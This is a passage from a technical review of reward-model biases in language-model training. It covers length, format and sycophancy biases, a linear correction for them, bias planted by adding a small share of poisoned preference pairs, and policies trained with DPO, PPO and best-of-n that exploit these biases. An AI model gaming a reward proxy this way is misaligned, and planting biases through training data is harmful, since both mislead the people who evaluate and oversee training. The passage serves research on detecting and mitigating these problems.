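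Srivastava and colleagues assume the products in their theory and don't estimate their coefficients, so their results don't measure how large these terms are. Their experiments do show that a list of one or two features would be incomplete. A standard reward model based on Gemma-2-9B ranked 80.6% of pairs correctly on RewardBench but only about 60% on a version with meaning-preserving changes, including paraphrases, odd punctuation, and irrelevant text or code.

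To make reward models less sensitive to such changes, Srivastava and colleagues used language models to create extra training pairs. In some pairs, the responses differ in one causal attribute. For others, they matched two responses with an unrelated question and labeled them a tie, because neither response answers it. With this training, accuracy rose to 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on the altered version. The tie labels penalize a bonus that applies everywhere. In the quadratic model, however, they don't penalize a bonus that appears only in relevant responses, because C is zero for both responses and so the product is too.

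Srivastava and colleagues add that causal and spurious attributes can change each other. A longer explanation may also be clearer, and rewriting a response in a different style can alter its content. A composite proxy keeps the bonus formula separate from V, but the policy still may not be able to earn the bonus without changing V. Self-praise in CHERRL was probably an example of a bonus behavior that also changed V.

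### Biases that a linear correction removes

Fein and colleagues asked which biases a single linear correction can remove. They recorded a reward model's internal activations, a vector h, on pairs of responses that differ in one respect, such as verbose and concise versions of a correct solution. The difference between the two average vectors, scaled to length one, is a direction p. They then removed from each activation its component along p:

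$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

If the final layer computes the reward from activations h as w·h plus a constant, removing the component of h along the unit vector p subtracts (w·p)(p·h) from the reward. This removes a bias term αB, with B = p·h and α = w·p. The feature B comes from the model's activations instead of a word count, but it is still added to the rest of the reward. The method therefore works best on biases that already have roughly this additive form.

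The table gives results for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The last three rows use MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions.

| Bias | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Accuracy lost when the correct solution is verbose | 25.0 points | 6.4 points |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Position | Spread of accuracy across answer positions | 5.3 points | 4.2 points |
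| Agreement with the user | Accepts a wrong suggestion after choosing correctly alone | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| Agreement with the user | Accepts a right suggestion after choosing wrongly alone | 82.6% | 37.2% |

The correction nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. It also worked well for length on most of them, although the gap for Skywork-Llama-8B only shrank from 7.5 points to 5.5. Results for position were uneven. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the spread fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the DeBERTa model but barely changed for two of the others, so position bias fits Fein and colleagues' label "low-complexity" only loosely.

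The correction worked poorly on sycophancy, or agreement with the user. It reduced harmful agreement in most cases but usually reduced useful agreement by more. On the mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B became more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. The model apparently represents "this matches what the user said" and "this is likely to be right" along much the same direction, so subtracting along that direction cannot remove one and keep the other. Fein and colleagues put a preference for particular models' writing styles in the same category. Its correlation with reward averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, and they argue that the preference comes from several sources that depend on the prompt.

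Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. However, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing a bias from the scores doesn't guarantee a better policy, because optimization may shift to another bias. They also cite a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer response. On those prompts, length probably carried information about quality.

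### A bias planted through data

An experimenter can also plant a bias in the training data and let the reward model learn it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) started with 71,600 pairs of responses and deleted every example that contained the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which a response with bold text or a list beat the same response without it. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on this data and tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in format.

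| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

About 500 pairs, or 0.7% of the data, were enough to create a strong preference for bold text. For lists, most of the effect came from the first hundred or so pairs. There is therefore no fixed rule for converting the amount of planted data into an α.

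If the gold reward is indifferent to bold, the bold version wins all 200 pairs under a composite proxy with any positive α. With the learned bias, it won 88% of pairs, so the learned effect isn't positive for every response. The effect probably depends on what the text says or which words are bold. Two hand-written bonuses would simply add, but the learned biases toward bold text and lists competed during training. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues planted equal amounts of both, the preference for bold text dominated, so they used twice as many list pairs to balance them.

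They then trained policies on the biased reward models. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of responses, while iterative DPO draws new ones from the updated policy each round. With the same number of queries to the reward model, iterative DPO and PPO both increased the use of bold text and lists more than offline DPO did. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, the iterative DPO policy used these formats about as often as the offline policy trained on 60,000, and later rounds increased their use further. Best-of-n also exploited the biases.

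A learned bias can spread beyond the feature that the experimenter planted. A reward model trained on pairs in which bold text wins may also favor headings, short sections or anything that looks organized, whereas a bonus that counts bold words can't reward a heading without bold in it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues didn't test this for their planted pairs, but they report a similar side effect in a reward model that other developers had fine-tuned on data meant to remove several biases. After the fine-tuning, the win rate of bold versions fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while that of lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

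A researcher could measure how far the planted bias spreads by training two reward models, one with the planted pairs and one without, putting their scores on a common scale and subtracting. The difference would estimate the learned bias B for any response, including those with headings or tables. The researcher would need to train each model several times to separate the planted bias from random variation.

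The additive form worked surprisingly well for removing format bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs whose sum had to explain the preferences. A penalty pushed one output to be uncorrelated with the number of bold words or list items and the other to correlate with it. The better of their two training procedures lowered the win rate for bold versions from 89% to 54.5% and left accuracy on other comparisons about the same. Deleting every pair that contained the formats was much worse, discarding 57% of the data and cutting accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%.

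### When the gold model is wrong

All these comparisons treat the gold reward as correct, but it may have the same biases. Suppose the gold model's score is V = Q + 0.1L, where Q is actual quality and L is length in hundreds of words. An experimenter who adds a bonus of 0.2L trains the policy on Q + 0.3L. If responses grow by 300 words and lose 0.2 points of quality, the gold reward rises by 0.1 and the experimenter records an improvement. A control run without the bonus (α = 0) doesn't solve the problem, because the gold model still adds 0.1 for every hundred words.

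If the gold model penalizes length, the error is in the opposite direction. When the gold score is V = Q − 0.1L, where Q is true quality and L is length, adding a bonus of 0.1L makes the "biased" proxy exactly equal to Q. At the same KL divergence, the run with the planted bias would produce better responses than the run without it, but those responses would get lower gold scores.

Commonly used judges do have such preferences. In tests by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in 75.8%. Rubrics can also favor length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubric-based training that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. Longer responses to the same prompt satisfied more of these criteria.

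A composite proxy is more exposed to the gold model's mistakes than a learned proxy is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxy, because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. A composite proxy has no such gap because it contains the gold score itself, so the policy earns full reward for any response that the gold model wrongly scores highly. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is the difference between gold labels and what people want.

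The gold model can also score good responses too low, especially if a bonus pushes the policy toward text unlike anything in the gold model's training data. Part of a recorded decline in gold score may then be due to this error. In Kim and Seo's long runs with a length reward, repetition rose and GPT-4 rated the responses less relevant, which suggests that at least some of the decline was real.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, illustrate how little a standard accuracy figure guarantees. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on votes on Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of the vote-based labels in a held-out set. They used the gold model's labels to train smaller judges, some of which gave a verdict immediately while others reasoned first. They then trained story-writing policies on the judges' verdicts. In seven of eight matched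 comparisons, the policy trained on immediate verdicts reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. But in one of those comparisons, 94% of the stories this policy wrote at its peak opened with the same line.

The 79% figure comes from stories that people wrote, so it doesn't show how well the gold model scores stories from a policy like this. More fundamentally, a gold reward that scores the response to each prompt separately can't detect that the stories are alike. Each story may deserve its score on its own, even though a reader who saw 20 of them would be unimpressed.

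### Checking the gold reward

The most direct check is to use a second gold model. Raychev and colleagues had a larger judge compare 40 pairs of stories in each of two settings, with the stories taken from each policy's peak. The gold model's ratings can be converted into expected win rates and compared with the second judge's verdicts.

| Size of the training judge | Expected from the gold ratings | Second judge |
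|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68% | 42.5% (17 of 40) |
| 14 billion parameters | 82% | 62.5% (25 of 40) |

The second judge favored the same policy much less often than the gold ratings imply, and in the first setting it favored the other policy. Samples of 40 are small, and Raychev and colleagues call the overall result inconclusive. Unlike the stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout*, the second judge belongs to the same model family as the gold model, so agreement between the two would have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

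Raychev and colleagues suggest another test for a gold model that may be unreliable on optimized responses. The test would compare its verdicts with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on pairs from early and late in policy training. If the two models agree more on the late pairs, the gold model may be reverting to preferences it had before it was trained on votes. This would show a change in how the gold model judges, but not which verdicts are right.

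Comparing responses of similar length addresses double counting. In the Gemma results above, the uncorrected reward model had a slightly higher ordinary win rate than ODIN, but ODIN was ahead once the benchmark controlled for length. Both gaps are about half a point, too small to settle which model is better, but they show that the adjustment can reverse a ranking. However, length control also discards any real improvement that needed more words.

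Human ratings are the remaining check, but people share some of the biases. In nearly 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot site, the preferred responses averaged 192 words and the others 160, and 7.6% of the preferred ones contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the others. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that people favor length, bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 does, and that they don't share its preference for emojis and links. These are correlations, and the longer responses may have been better. To limit the effect of these biases, an experimenter using a length bonus could show raters pairs of responses, one from the run's peak gold score and one from its end, matched for length and stripped of formatting, without revealing which is which. If the raters favor the earlier responses about as often as the gold scores predict, the gold model's error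 probably doesn't fully explain the decline in score.
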